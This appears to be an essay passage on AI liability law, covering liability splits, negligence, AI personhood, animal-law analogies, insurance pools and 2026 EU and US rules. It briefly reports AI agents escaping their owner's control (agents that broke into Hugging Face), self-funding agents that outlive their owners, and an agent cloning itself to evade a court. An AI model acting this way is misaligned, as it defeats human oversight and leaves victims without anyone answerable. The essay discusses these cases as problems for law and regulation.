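How the law divides liability can affect whether the harm happens. Suppose a developer can spend 6,000 on a precaution that lowers the chance of a 1,000,000 loss by one percentage point. The precaution prevents an average loss of 10,000 (0.01 × 1,000,000), so it is worth taking. Assume that the developer cares only about money and that the law imposes strict liability, which AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains as liability regardless of how careful the defendant was.

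| Liability rule | What the precaution saves the developer | Does it spend 6,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays the full loss | 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 | Yes |
| Developer and deployer each pay half | 0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000 | No |
| Developer owes the full loss but has only 300,000 | 0.01 × 300,000 = 3,000 | No |

Splitting the loss equally leads to the worse outcome, even though it looks fair. Here the developer takes the precaution only if it bears more than 60% of the loss and has more than 600,000 to lose. This is diffusion of responsibility caused by financial incentives rather than psychology. The developer has the same control and knowledge in all three rows, so it is equally culpable for skipping the precaution, but it has less reason to take it when it stands to lose less.

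A contract could solve the problem of the equal split. The deployer also saves 5,000 if the developer takes the precaution, so it could offer the developer 2,000 towards the cost. The developer would then gain 1,000 and the deployer 3,000. But the deployer has to know that the precaution exists and be able to check that the developer took it. And if a model has 10,000 deployers, each would prefer the others to pay.

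The main alternative to strict liability is negligence, under which the developer pays only if it failed to take precautions a reasonably prudent person would have taken. Suppose a precaution costs 6,000 and cuts the risk of a 1,000,000 loss from 3% to 2%. If courts made a careless developer pay for every accident, skipping the precaution would cost it 30,000 on average, so it would spend the 6,000, even if it had to pay only half of each loss. But the precaution would have prevented only one accident in three. If each victim must prove that carelessness *probably* caused her own accident, and nobody can tell which accidents were avoidable, all the victims lose and the developer saves nothing by being careful. The developer's incentive to take care therefore depends heavily on who has to prove causation.

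These calculations leave out reputation, regulation and conscience, all of which may lead a developer to act when liability alone would not. They also assume that the developer knows the probabilities, but developers of general AI mostly do not know them.

### The AI as a legal person

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argues that the law may sometimes need to make the AI itself answerable. The paper treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart, giving an AI the duty to pay damages, for example, without the right to vote. It does not claim that AIs are conscious or deserve human rights.

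Leibo and colleagues' central case is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be no owner to sue. They point out that shipowners posed a similar problem in maritime law, because they were often abroad or hidden behind other companies. Courts can therefore "arrest" a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or order its software shut down. Leibo and colleagues would require such agents to register and hold capital or insurance, and AI model suppliers could refuse service to agents without a valid registration.

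Leibo and colleagues borrow another idea from Roman law. An owner could give a slave a fund, called a *peculium*, to do business with, and the owner's liability was usually limited to the value of the fund. That limit becomes dangerous if a wealthy developer can place each risky agent in its own legal person with 300,000 in the bank, deliberately recreating the situation in the third row of the table. Leibo and colleagues would still pursue an operator who can be found, and they make their strongest case for agents without one. Lawmakers would have to keep legal personhood restricted to those agents, while companies would have a strong incentive to lobby against the restriction.

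Another weakness of the comparison with ships is that seizing a program may not stop it, because there may be copies elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might clone itself under a new name, as some dishonest companies close and reopen to escape their debts. A court can put pressure on the agent by freezing its account or cutting off its computing power. Governments could probably give courts those powers without making the agent a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang note that Idaho banned legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024.

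Weinstock and his Harvard colleagues Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain draw a similar conclusion from medieval English animal law. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2026), Weinstock presented that law as a framework the legal system already has. The group sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can answer for them.

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
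| Low risk | Pomeranian, such as a city's advice chatbot | Fox, such as a freely copied open model |
| High risk | Pit bull, such as a system that sorts emergency patients | Wolf, such as agents that earn money and create more agents |

AI agents can be compared to animals that differ in how dangerous they are and whether they have an owner. Owners pay for harm done by both Pomeranians and pit bulls, but the law regulates pit bulls more closely. It mostly tolerates foxes, which are ownerless but low-risk. Medieval England exterminated its wolves, but the Harvard group would only keep the equivalent agents, those that are ownerless and high-risk, away from anything dangerous. The group also suggests digital "dog tags" that record an agent's owner and permissions. Weinstock would consider treating any remaining ownerless, high-risk agents somewhat like corporations. *Legal Infrastructure for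 Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) also recommends a system for registering and identifying autonomous agents.

The model's best feature is its distinction between being dangerous and having no owner, which people easily confuse. Harvard Magazine itself presents the agents that broke into Hugging Face as one version of the wolf, but they belonged to OpenAI and ran on its computers, so they were escaped pit bulls. An owner who loses control of an animal still owns it. If developers stopped being owners when they lost control of their AI, the most careless would have the best defence.

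Tagging and registering AI agents, as we do with dogs, seems more useful than granting them legal personhood, because it ties each agent to an owner from the start. Registration can't help when an agent's maker deliberately avoids it, but neither can personhood unless a court can find something to seize.

### A compulsory insurance pool

If the law required the developer that has only 300,000 to insure the whole 1,000,000, victims would be paid. The developer might also take the precaution, provided the insurer could observe it and lowered the premium by about 10,000 in return.

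A pool that charges everyone the same would discourage precautions. If 100 developers shared all losses equally, a precaution that saved the pool 10,000 would save the developer that paid for it only 100. The psychiatric paper warns similarly that no-fault funds in medicine may compensate patients more easily but do too little to discourage carelessness, unless regulators also enforce standards and the fund can recover money from those at fault.

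Hilbert mentions vaccine compensation as a model. The American scheme pays people for certain injuries without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. It suits vaccines because regulators test them before use and doctors have studied their side effects for decades. General AI has no comparable record, so an insurer setting a premium would be guessing, as the rating agencies did with new kinds of mortgage.

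Pooling also works badly when many losses happen together. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, so one flaw could harm all their customers in the same week, just as a fall in house prices hit mortgages across the country. The United States handles a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring each operator to buy its own insurance and to contribute to a common fund if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage. This gives every operator a reason to worry about the others' safety, and a similar arrangement may suit the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

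A pool makes sure that somebody pays, but payment alone doesn't make a developer accountable, because the developer could settle every claim through its insurer without explaining its decisions. Payments from a pool should therefore come with an investigation that has access to the developer's records, and the pool should be able to reclaim the money from anyone found seriously at fault.

### The law in late 2026

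The European Union has gone furthest towards making developers pay. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to bring it into national law. The directive treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each can be held liable for all of it.

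The Directive keeps a defence that resembles Matthias's argument. A manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. A company therefore cannot rely on its own ignorance. Member states may exclude the defence for certain products.

It also allows only natural persons to claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use professionally. It would not cover purely financial losses like Jake Moffatt's overpaid air fare, or the costs of a company such as Hugging Face.

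A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, including claims against businesses that use AI. If a claimant showed that a defendant had breached a relevant duty, and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI did, courts would have presumed that the breach caused the result. That could have helped victims who cannot tell whether theirs was the one accident in three that could have been avoided. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and has since withdrawn it. Claims based on fault therefore depend on the separate laws of 27 countries.

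In the United States, liability for AI still comes mostly from state law. California has banned one form of the diffusion argument. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in the state's courts that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault, so the law leaves open which human should answer. The AI Agent Accountability Act, announced in October 2026, is still a proposal. Singapore issued a discussion paper in May 2026 and is still consulting.

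Developers write many of the rules themselves in their contracts. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users outside Europe required them to check the accuracy of its models' output, and limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's commercial terms have made customers responsible for judging whether the model's output suits their purpose and when a person should review it. But both companies have also promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims.

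It is reasonable to ask a customer to check a medical answer before using it, but less reasonable when the customer has bought an agent so that nobody has to check each step. In the worked example, a contract term that moved the whole loss to the deployer would reduce the precaution's value to the developer from 10,000 to zero. Such terms bind only the parties who agree to them, so a pedestrian, patient or job applicant harmed by the system has not given up any claim against the developer. The new European Directive goes further and prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person.
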